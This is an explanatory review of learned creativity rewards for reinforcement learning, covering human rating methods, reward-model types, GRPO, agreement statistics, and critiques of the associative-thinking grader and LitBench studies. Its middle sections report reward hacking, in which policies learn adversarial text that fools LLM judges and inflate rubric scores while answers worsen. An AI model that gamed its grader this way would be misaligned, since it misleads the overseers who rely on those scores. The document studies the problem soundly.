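# Learned rewards for creativity: agreement with human judgment and the spread of reward scores under reinforcement learning

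## Background: creativity ratings, reward models and reinforcement learning

A learned reward for creativity is a model, called the *reward model*, that scores how creative a story, poem, image or idea is, in place of a human rater. A second model, the *policy*, learns from these scores through reinforcement learning. It generates outputs, called *rollouts*, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kinds of output that scored higher.

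In mathematics or programming, a few lines of code can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the program against tests. A short story has no answer key, because two writers given the same prompt can produce different and equally valid stories, as *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls the notion of a single ground truth meaningless for this kind of writing. Human readers could score the stories in principle, but training requires too many scores. The mathematics training run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used about 144,000 questions with 64 rollouts for each, so one pass through the questions takes about 9.2 million scores. Another model therefore does the scoring, and someone has to check its scores against human opinion, which is itself imperfect.

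### How people rate creativity

Psychologists usually call a product creative when it is both original and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, appropriate or effective. A random string of words is original but has no value, while a competent detective story with a clichéd ending has some value but little originality. Some researchers also require surprise, including Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) in *Creative Preference Optimization*.

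In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced a way to measure creativity without first settling how to define it. She proposed that a product is "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", where appropriate observers are people who know the field. Her procedure, the consensual assessment technique (CAT), became a standard in creativity research, and *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reviews how researchers have applied it. Judges with experience in the field rate a set of works independently, each in a different random order, without training, discussion or a supplied definition. They rate the works relative to one another, so they compare a student's poem with the other student poems in the set rather than with the work of great poets. When the task is new, they also rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher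 can check whether the creativity ratings measure something different. The researcher then computes how closely the judges agree, with 0.70 as the customary minimum.

That threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the number of raters, because the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, rises when there are more raters as well as when they agree more. In one comparison that Cseh and Jeffries describe, 106 college students rated over 200 poems and reached an alpha of 0.94, while ten expert poets reached 0.83. With only ten of the students, alpha fell to 0.53.

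Raters differ for several reasons. Expertise matters more in some fields than in others, and novices agree more closely with experts on short stories than on poetry. Long rating sessions seem to tire judges. Some raters are also stricter than others. Film critics rank films in much the same order as ordinary viewers but give markedly lower scores. If one judge always scores two points higher than another, their ratings are consistent, but they disagree about how creative each work is. This distinction also matters in the later comparison of models with people.

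People also attend to different things when they judge originality, and a small change in the instructions can shift what they attend to. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to design problems for originality, uncommonness, remoteness from everyday ideas, and cleverness. Half the raters first saw three example solutions with scores. Their ratings of remoteness and originality were less closely related than the other raters', but their ratings were no closer to the reference scores.

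Originality may be the harder half of the definition to agree on. In *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, three expert players reached an alpha of 0.897 on whether a solution was correct and 0.627 on whether it was original. Sometimes the method fails outright. Five expert judges of haiku in *Relationships among creativity indices* agreed so poorly, with an intraclass correlation below 0.20, that the researchers dropped the ratings. (An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the works and not from the raters. The version in that study also counts a difference in strictness as disagreement.)

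A "human score" is therefore calculated from ratings that have already been processed. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected more than 200,000 responses to creativity tests, each rated by between two and 75 people. They used a statistical model to find and drop raters whose scores carried little information, then combined the remaining ratings into one number per response. Any disagreement left among the raters limits how closely a model can match that number.

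### Three kinds of scorer

A *Bradley-Terry reward model* gives each output one number. It learns from pairs of outputs in which people preferred one to the other, and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen story. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen story is two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen story's score relative to the other's. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so a score of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other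 scores from the same model.

A *generative reward model* is a language model trained to write its verdict as text. Fein and colleagues trained one version to output only the letter of the better story and another to write its reasoning first. Li and colleagues' model compares two continuations of a story on coherence, originality, emotional engagement and other qualities before choosing the better one. Using these pairwise verdicts in reinforcement learning requires converting them into a numeric reward for each rollout, for instance by counting its wins.

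A *prompted judge* is an off-the-shelf language model that is instructed to score or compare outputs but has not been trained for the task. Such judges tend to favour the output in one position in the prompt, so Fein and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

The two trained kinds usually get their labels from people. Fein and colleagues took theirs from readers' votes on Reddit. Li and colleagues started with over 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, then added pairs on which several commercial models gave the same verdict in both orders, so their reward model was partly trained on other models' verdicts. A prompted judge isn't trained on human creativity labels for the task, but labels can still influence its instructions. Fein and colleagues, for example, chose the wording of theirs by testing several prompts on labelled pairs. A fair check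 of any of the three needs human labels that were not used in building the scorer.

### One training step with GRPO

Most training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The earlier method, PPO, uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

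Suppose the policy writes five stories for one prompt. The reward model scores them 5, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Each score $r_i$ becomes an *advantage* $A_i$, the distance from the group mean $\mu$ in units of the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $G$ is 5, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The table also shows the ratings humans would have given the same stories on a ten-point scale. All its numbers are invented for illustration, and the update does not use the human ratings.

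| Story | Mean human rating | Reward score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | −1.41 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −0.71 |
| D | 6 | 6 | +0.71 |
| E | 8 | 7 | +1.41 |

The update then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in stories D and E somewhat more probable in its context, and every token in B and C less so. All tokens of a story share its advantage, the brilliant last line and the limp opening alike. Two brakes keep the step small. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises

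$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over tokens and stories. With ε at 0.2, say, a token in story E stops gaining once it has become 20% more probable. The other brake is a penalty on how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Such penalties are a standard guard against *overoptimisation*, training that keeps raising the reward score after human-judged quality has stopped rising or has begun to fall.

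The table also shows how the reward model's mistakes affect the update. Readers liked story A least, but the update doesn't push its probability up or down. Story B's probability is pushed down the most, even though readers thought it was better than A. GRPO uses the reward model's scores and not the human ratings, so it reinforces the reward model's ordering, including its errors.

Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so their average is zero whether a policy writes five excellent responses or five poor ones. Because advantages don't reflect the absolute level of the scores, tracking whether scores are rising requires recording the mean reward separately.

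Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. If the five scores were 5.0, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2, the advantages would be identical to those in the table, although the stories would differ by only a few tenths of a point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward prompts where scores barely vary, and mentions a proposal to remove the division. In mathematics, however, removing it gives less weight to hard questions that only a few rollouts solve. Li and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing when they train their reward model. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation with the formula above, which divides by the group size. Dividing by one less would shrink story E's advantage from 1.41 to 1.26. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the diversity of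 the rewards among the things the estimate depends on, and adds a small constant to the denominator for groups whose scores are all the same. A single very high score also raises the group's mean and can leave ordinary rollouts with negative advantages.

### Measuring agreement, and what a correlation misses

The same five stories serve to show the usual statistics for agreement between a reward model and people.

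*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each story, take the human rating's distance from the human mean and multiply it by the reward score's distance from the reward mean. Add up the products and divide by a term that scales the result to between −1 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{20 \times 10}} \approx 0.64$$

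*Spearman rank correlation* applies the same idea to ranks instead of scores. People rank the stories A to E as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, where 1 is the lowest, and the reward model ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. When there are no ties, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a story's two ranks and $n$ is the number of stories. The squared differences sum to 6, so the correlation is 0.70.

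*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the story people preferred. For example, five stories make ten pairs. If the model gets two of them wrong, A against B and A against C, its accuracy is 80%.

The same set of scores therefore gives a Pearson correlation of 0.64, a Spearman correlation of 0.70 and a pairwise accuracy of 80%. These figures are not interchangeable, partly because guessing gives a correlation of about zero but a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Pearson also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while the other two depend only on their order. If the reward model had given story E a 12 instead of a 7, the order would be the same and only Pearson would change, rising to 0.76.

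Adding a constant to every reward score changes none of the three statistics. For example, they stay the same if every score rises by two points, to 7, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

This can badly mislead researchers during training. Suppose the original scores come from the first day of a run and the shifted ones from five new stories on the last day, and that human raters, using the same scale throughout, give the new stories the same 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean reward has risen from 5 to 7, but the mean human rating is still 5. A researcher who checks the correlation on each day finds 0.64 both times and may conclude that the reward model is as trustworthy as ever. The model does order stories within each day as well as before, but a reward of 7 no longer indicates the same level of creativity as it did on the first day.

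The shift shows up in statistics that keep the units. *Signed bias*, the average of reward score minus human rating, goes from 0 to +2 in the example, and *mean absolute error*, the average size of the gap regardless of direction, goes from 1.2 to 2.0. (Both require the two scales to share units, which Bradley-Terry scores don't until someone calibrates them.) *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports both alongside the correlations. Nine people and two small open models from 2024 used a 100-point scale to score 300 answers from a very weak language model. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were about 23 points too high, while Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.340 and were about 9.5 points too high. The models differ modestly in correlation but by more than a factor of two in bias, which shows that the two have to be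 measured separately. This is a small single-author preprint, and only a fifth of its questions asked for writing, so the figures are weak evidence of how a strong current model would judge fiction.

Reward scores can drift even when the reward model's weights stay fixed, because the policy may move into kinds of writing that the model overrates. *DeepSeekMath* raises the concern that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tries retraining it during the run on fresh outputs, with 10% of the older data mixed in. Retraining a Bradley-Terry model may shift all its scores up or down, because the loss does not fix the zero point.

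### Three things called stability

"Stable" can refer to three separate quantities, and each needs its own measurement. Tiwari describes a judge as more stable when its repeated scores for the same answer vary less. Li and colleagues call a training run stable when it does not collapse or drift into exploiting its reward. A reader could also take "stable scores" to mean that a policy's outputs all score about the same.

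*Scoring noise* is the variance in the scores one judge gives the same output on repeated runs with the same instructions. A Bradley-Terry model computes its score without sampling any text, so its scoring noise is close to zero. Among language models that write their verdicts, scoring noise varies widely. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of Tiwari's answers, but its scores ran 23 points high, so low noise is not evidence of accuracy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair, and on more than a quarter of the tasks the figure was over 20%.

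Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which makes reversals more likely, and shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so some of the reversals come from a preference for whichever answer came first. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable words, reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them. Consistency also depends on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chat questions gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases, and all of the judges were more consistent on summaries.

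*Output spread* is the variance in scores across different outputs of one policy. To measure it, sample many rollouts for the same prompt and score each one. Pooling different prompts would mix in the fact that some prompts earn higher scores than others. The five stories have a variance of 2.0, but a noisy judge contributes part of that. If the noise is independent of the story, then

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{output spread} + \frac{\text{scoring noise}}{k}$$

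where $k$ is the number of times the judge scores each story before averaging. With a scoring noise of 0.5 and one call per story, only 1.5 of the 2.0 belongs to the stories; with five calls the noise adds just 0.1. This matters for GRPO as well. If five stories deserve the same score and the judge's noise alone separates them, dividing by the standard deviation still turns that noise into full-sized advantages, and the policy learns from nothing.

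*Movement of the mean* is the change in average reward as training proceeds. To measure it, researchers score rollouts from successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) on the same prompts with the same frozen scorer, then compare the averages. A change smaller than the noise in these averages is not worth discussing. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, repeated each model-based judgment ten times on 200 items per task, and the uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Two checkpoints from the same run may differ by even less than neighbouring models do.

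A clear rise in the mean reward doesn't show whether the stories improved or the scores became inflated, and only human judges can settle this. The same judges must rate the early and late stories, shuffled together and without dates, because under Amabile's rule judges compare works within a set. If one panel rated the early stories and another the late ones, each would spread its ratings around the middle of its own batch, and a real improvement could be hidden.

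## A prompted creativity grader: the associative-thinking reward of 2025

A prompted judge is the easiest creativity reward to build. In *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used one to score text for associative thinking, the linking of seemingly unrelated ideas. Many psychologists regard this as a core part of creativity. They reported that training models with this reward led to better stories, better charts and, for two of three models, better code.

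They also proposed three tests for such a reward: its scores should be consistent across repeated runs, correlate with human ratings of creativity, and predict performance on the task. These tests are sensible, but there is little evidence that their own reward passes them.

### What the grader counts

The grader treats each association in a text as a small idea and scores the text on four dimensions. Singh and colleagues adapted these dimensions from the psychologist J. P. Guilford's measures of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. *Novelty* is how unusual the associations are, *fluency* is how many distinct ones there are, *flexibility* is how many areas of meaning they come from, and *elaboration* is how much detail the text gives them.

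A story about a lighthouse might compare the beam to a metronome, the fog to an unpaid debt and the logbook to a letter from the sea. These three associations come from music, money and correspondence. A second story that compares the beam to a metronome, a drum and a ticking clock also has three associations, but they all concern rhythm, so it should score lower on flexibility. The first story's elaboration score depends on whether it develops the debt comparison after introducing it.

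Each dimension has a checklist of what the judge should look for, such as rare combinations of concepts for novelty. To write the checklists, the researchers had people annotate 50 samples on the same criteria, adjusted for annotator bias, and revised the wording until the judge's scores agreed with the human ones. A formula combines the four scores into a single reward. Singh and colleagues don't report the formula's weights or name the judge model.

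The dimensions suit a list of uses for a brick, where ten ideas are usually better than three. They suit a story less well, since one strong idea can be enough, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. None of the four definitions covers whether the plot is coherent. Fluency and elaboration may also favor longer stories, which have room for more comparisons and detail.

This problem has occurred with checklist rewards in other fields. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions with lists of criteria as the reward. Even with an accurate grader, judges preferred the trained model when they had the list but the original when they didn't. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria for whether something is present, while its answers had become less correct, concise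 and relevant. Training a storytelling model with a creativity checklist that counts associations could have the same effect, though Singh and colleagues did not test for it.

The training was small, with 100 iterations of 32 rollouts each, or 3,200 rollouts per model, and took about two and a half hours on eight H100 GPUs. The researchers list three algorithms, PPO, GRPO and the older REINFORCE, but don't say which one produced the reported results. They give results for Deepseek-distill-7B, Phi-4-13B and Phi-3.5-instruct. Phi-3.5-instruct is missing from their list of models, which instead includes two OpenAI models that have no results.

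### Consistent scores on a fixed set

For the first test, Singh and colleagues scored a fixed set of outputs repeatedly and found low variance, which they describe as stability. This measures noise in the scoring, not how much the outputs differ from one another. A policy that wrote the lighthouse story for every prompt could pass the test, and the reward wouldn't penalise it, because flexibility compares associations within one text and not across rollouts.

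Singh and colleagues call the variance between repeated scores "low" but give no figure in the text, and the word means little unless that variance is compared with the differences between stories in a group. If repeated scores of the same story had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the stories in a group also differed by a standard deviation of 0.02, half of the variance that GRPO learns from would be noise. The plot they cite for stability doesn't allow this comparison, because it tracks scores during training, when the stories are changing too.

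### How much a correlation of 0.78 tells

For the second test, the researchers compared the reward with human creativity ratings on a sample of stories and found a Pearson correlation of 0.78. They also give figures for each model:

| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Mean reward | Mean human rating | Storytelling gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-distill-7B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 3.5 | 12.1% |
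| Phi-4-13B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 3.8 | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-instruct | 0.80 | 0.70 | 3.7 | 9.8% |

A correlation of 0.78 is high for such a subjective judgment, but its reliability depends on how many stories people rated, which Singh and colleagues do not state. The only sample size they mention is the 50 annotated samples used for the checklists, so 50 is a reasonable trial value for the number of stories.

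The usual way to put a margin of error on a correlation is Fisher's transformation. Sample correlations cannot exceed 1, so their errors are lopsided when the true value is high. Fisher's formula stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.78}{0.22} \approx 1.045$$

On this scale the standard error depends only on the number of stories $n$:

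$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{47}} \approx 0.146$$

The 95% interval for $z$ is 1.045 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or about 0.759 to 1.331. Converting both ends back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives a correlation between 0.64 and 0.87. With 20 stories the interval would be 0.52 to 0.91, and with 200 it would be 0.72 to 0.83. So the reward is almost certainly related to the raters' judgments of creativity, but with 50 stories the correlation could be anywhere from moderate to very strong.

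The differences between the three models are too small to interpret. People would have had to rate about 490 stories from each model for the gap between 0.75 and 0.80 to be statistically significant.

The interval accounts only for chance in which stories were sampled. It doesn't account for any overlap between those stories and the ones used to tune the checklists, and Singh and colleagues don't say whether there was any. If there was, the reported correlation is too high, because revising a checklist until it agrees with 50 annotations also fits it to chance features of those 50. As a rough illustration, if ten checklists would each reach a correlation of 0.70 on a very large set of stories, the best of the ten on a sample of 50 would average about 0.80, assuming their errors were independent. Real checklists share most of their wording and would be tested on the same stories, so their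 errors would be correlated and the inflation would be smaller.

It also matters whether the models wrote the rated stories before or after training. If they wrote them before, the correlation describes the kind of writing the policy started from and may not hold for the kind that training leads to. The figures above are labeled only with the models' names, so it is unclear which was the case.

The raters' agreement with one another is also missing. If the average human rating had a reliability of 0.70, the customary minimum from the previous section, even a perfect grader would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70), so 0.78 would be close to the best attainable. With a reliability of 0.90, the expected maximum would be 0.95, leaving the grader more room to improve.

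The mean scores add little evidence that the reward agrees with human judgment. They put the three models in the same order as the human ratings do, but two random orderings of three things match one time in six. The means also don't show whether the reward is too high, because Singh and colleagues do not give the endpoints of the human scale. A rating of 3.5 is 62.5% of the way up a scale from 1 to 5, which is below Deepseek's mean reward of 0.68, but 70% of the way up a scale from 0 to 5, which is above it.

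### Whether a higher reward means better stories

The third test is whether the reward predicts performance. Average reward and task performance peaked at around the same point in training, and storytelling scores ended 9.8 to 13.4% above those of the base models. But rising and leveling off together is weak evidence that one drives the other, since almost anything that changes steadily during training would follow the same path. Phi-3.5-instruct, the model on which the reward agreed best with people, had the smallest storytelling gain, although three models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

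The evaluator released with LitBench, a language model that Fein and colleagues trained on readers' votes, also scored the stories. Singh and colleagues do not say which kind of score the 12.1% refers to, or whether it is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. A percentage would be meaningless for a Bradley-Terry score because the zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 3.0 to 3.4 is a gain of 13%, but only 3% if ten is added to every score.

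Code offers a more objective check, because the score is the share of programs that pass their tests. After training, this score rose by 8.3% for Deepseek and 7.2% for Phi-4 but fell by 1.5% for Phi-3.5. A second table, which appears to make the same comparison between base and trained models, gives 7.9%, 6.3% and −1.2%. The tables also differ slightly on charts, where Phi-4 gained 10.2% in one and 10.0% in the other. Only one of the six figures that appear in both tables matches. The discrepancies are all below one point and don't change the overall pattern, but Singh and colleagues do not explain them. They also write that training helped "across all models and domains" by 8 to 13%, which does not fit the drop for Phi-3.5 in both tables.

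Even for the solid gains in code, the cause is unclear, because the researchers compared each trained model only with its untrained version, not with one trained on a different reward. Mahmoud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models improved substantially under spurious rewards, so some of the improvement may not come from rewarding associative thinking. A run of the same length that rewarded, say, tidy formatting would have given a useful baseline.

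A better test of prediction would change only the judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They measured how accurate each judge was, how often it repeated its verdict across five calls, and how well a policy did after training on its scores. In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With their stronger judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to ties, because true-or-false verdicts often gave several responses the same reward, and GRPO cannot learn from the differences between responses with equal rewards.

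Many of the differences between their policies were small compared with the variation between runs, and stronger models supplied both the reference labels and the final grades. Still, the result supports running all three of Singh and colleagues' tests separately, because a grader that agrees well with people doesn't necessarily train the best policy.

### When related models do the grading

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using language models as graders raises a concern about circularity, "especially when both training and evaluation depend on similar LLM architectures". For example, if the training judge and the evaluator both overrate ornate similes, training would fill the stories with similes and raise the evaluator's score. The higher score would look like independent confirmation that the stories had improved, even if readers found them no better.

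Preference leakage is one measured form of this, in which a judge favours models trained on text from models related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports an average bias score of 19.3% when the model that wrote the training data was derived from the judge and both worked from the same instructions. The score was 8.9% when the two belonged to the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series. These percentages don't carry over to reinforcement learning, because the models were trained on a related model's text, not its scores. They still suggest choosing an evaluator from another family. The LitBench evaluator also has the advantage that its training labels came from readers.

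Using an unrelated judge doesn't fully prevent exploitation, because some tricks work on many models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on judges that reason before answering scored very well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge by learning to produce adversarial outputs, text that exploits the judge. The same outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark graded by a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such failures, reports that policies trained this way won 89.6% of the time on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts. A policy could easily achieve a 13% storytelling gain from a single model-based evaluator without writing better stories.

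Mahmoud and colleagues tried to detect this by having three judges from different developers recheck the training judge's decisions. When the weak GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for medical questions, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A similar panel could have rescored the stories that Singh and colleagues collected. Better still, the human raters they already had could have compared stories from before and after training.

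### A reward from a word game

Another way to reduce circularity is to stop using a model to judge creativity. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on a simplified version of Codenames, a word-association game. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue that should connect as many of them as possible. A second player sees the board and the clue and has to guess the targets.

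In half of the training tasks the policy gives the clue. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stay fixed, plays the guesser, and its guesses determine the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{targets guessed}}{\text{all targets}} - \frac{\text{non-targets guessed}}{\text{all non-targets}} - \frac{\text{guesses not on the board}}{\text{all guesses}}$$

Suppose the targets are *chair*, *altar* and *stage*, the other words are *salt* and *wave*, and the policy gives the clue "platform". If Gemini guesses all three targets, the reward is 1. If it guesses *stage*, *altar* and *wave*, the reward is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. A clue meant for only two of the three targets gets at most 2/3, which encourages clues that connect all three. Breaking the rules, for example by using a word on the board as the clue, gives a reward of −1.

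In the other half of the tasks, the policy guesses from a stored clue, and a program can score its guesses without a judge. Even in the clue-giving half, Gemini never rates a clue's creativity. It can still bias the reward toward clues that it interprets correctly, whether or not a person would. The formula also has no term for originality. The clue "ocean" for *tide*, *wave* and *salt* would earn full marks, so a rising mean reward shows that the policy communicates associations better, but not that they are more unusual.

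Deshpande and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 230 steps of 1,024 rollouts. That is about 74 times as many rollouts as Singh and colleagues used per model. Then they ran ten creativity benchmarks, most of which look nothing like the game. The table gives scores before and after training on four of the measures:

| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
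|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of uses for everyday objects (1–5) | 2.50 → 2.50 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 3.37 → 3.35 |
| Creativity of five-sentence stories (1–5) | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Creativity of 1,000-word stories (0–100) | 31.42 → 31.71 | 39.25 → 39.61 | 48.20 → 48.84 |
| Share of distinct words across 100 lists of unrelated words | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.28 |

The largest model improved on 20 of 23 metrics, and Deshpande and colleagues call the gains modest but consistent. By their count, it improved on eight of the ten benchmarks. If training had no effect and each benchmark were equally likely to rise or fall, a model would improve on eight or more about 5% of the time, and the best of three models would do so more often. The 4B model improved on 12 metrics and got worse on 10, close to what chance would produce. The individual gains are also small. On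 the five-sentence stories, the 8B model gained a total of 13 points across 70 stories, all written from seven prompts.

The clearest change was in vocabulary, which can be measured without a judge. When the researchers asked for ten unrelated words a hundred times, the two smaller models used a much narrower range of words after training than before. For the 1.7B model, the share of distinct words fell by half. Deshpande and colleagues describe this as a known side effect of reinforcement learning. Scoring the creativity of one story at a time can miss this loss of variety across outputs.

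The evaluation may also be circular. The main text lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge for the creativity tests, but the appendix prompts list Gemini 2.5 Flash for three of them, including the uses for objects and the five-sentence stories. If the appendix is right, the model whose guesses set the reward also graded those results. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that judge bias could affect both stages, and that they ran no experiment to separate the effect of the word game from that of reinforcement learning in general. Singh and colleagues' work has the same gap.

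Two of the benchmarks resemble the game and have answer keys, so judge bias cannot affect them. One asks for a word that links three others, and the 8B model's correct answers rose from 93 to 95 out of 271. The other is the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, which involves sorting 16 words into four groups. The share of puzzles the model solved completely fell from 51% to 47%, which Deshpande and colleagues attribute to longer reasoning that more often broke the puzzle's rules.

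## Story reward models trained on reader votes: LitBench

The storytelling gains that Singh and colleagues reported came from a LitBench evaluator, so their value depends on how well that evaluator agrees with readers. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts, reply with short stories and upvote the stories they like. The forum has over a million stories, and using its votes is far cheaper than paying people to compare stories. The first version came out in July 2025 and the published version in March 2026.

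### From votes to pairs

Each LitBench item is a pair of stories for the same prompt, labeled by which got more votes. Because vote counts depend on more than the story, Fein and colleagues filtered the data heavily. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, since small counts are noisy, and stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens. They also required the winner's lead to be at least 25% of the winner's votes. If the loser has 10 votes, for example, the winner needs at least 14, because a 3-vote lead would be only 23% of 13.

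A label at that minimum is still weak. If each of the 24 votes were equally likely to go to either story, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur 54% of the time. Many pairs have much larger leads, but some labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect judge of readers' tastes would score below 100%.

A story posted soon after the prompt also has longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the later story got more votes.

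In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65.25% of the time, so a program could have reached 65% accuracy just by counting words. The researchers grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until winners were shorter as often as they were longer, and by similar amounts. Always choosing the longer story is now right about 50% of the time.

This left 43,827 training pairs, drawn from 50,309 stories, and 2,480 test pairs, drawn from 3,543 stories. The training stories all date from before 2023 and the test stories from January 2023 onward. This split makes it less likely that the test stories were in the prompted judges' training data.

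To check the filters, Fein and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on two larger, less filtered sets. Without the timing rule, accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at about 65%, despite 395,000 training pairs. With the timing rule but no length balancing, accuracy levelled off at about 70% with 1.03 million training pairs, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The same model was more accurate when trained on the much smaller LitBench set.

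The larger set also seems to have lacked the 10-vote minimum, so length may not explain the whole shortfall. The test pairs went through the same filters as the LitBench training pairs, which favours a model trained on those pairs. Checking whether the filters also bring the labels closer to readers' opinions of the stories would require ratings from outside Reddit.

### Agreement on human-written stories

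The table compares trained reward models with prompted judges on the 2,480 test pairs:

| Scorer | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model (Llama-8B), trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative model, trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
| Generative model, trained to reason first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2% |
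| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58.1% |

Sampling error on 2,480 pairs is about ±1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the trained models' lead over Claude. But the prompted judges all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current models might narrow or close the gap.

The judges may also have been doing different tasks, because Fein and colleagues chose the prompt separately for each family of models. Three of their six prompt templates were for predicting which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and the others were for judging features such as imagery and originality or simply the quality of the writing.

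Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise to judgments about stories, although *WritingPreferenceBench*, covered in the next section, suggests the opposite. Poor explanations could also account for the drop. Fein and colleagues trained their reasoning model on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70.2% of the time as a judge.

### The best and worst of 64 machine-written stories

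Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on machine-written stories, the kind it would score during reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts and scored the stories with the Llama-8B Bradley-Terry model. They then showed the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt to 46 crowd-workers in the US and UK, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

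Those are the published figures. In the first version, Fein and colleagues gave 57% and 41%, leaving 2% unexplained, and called the result a "40% disagreement rate". Disagreement is closer to 44% in the published figures. The first version also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task.

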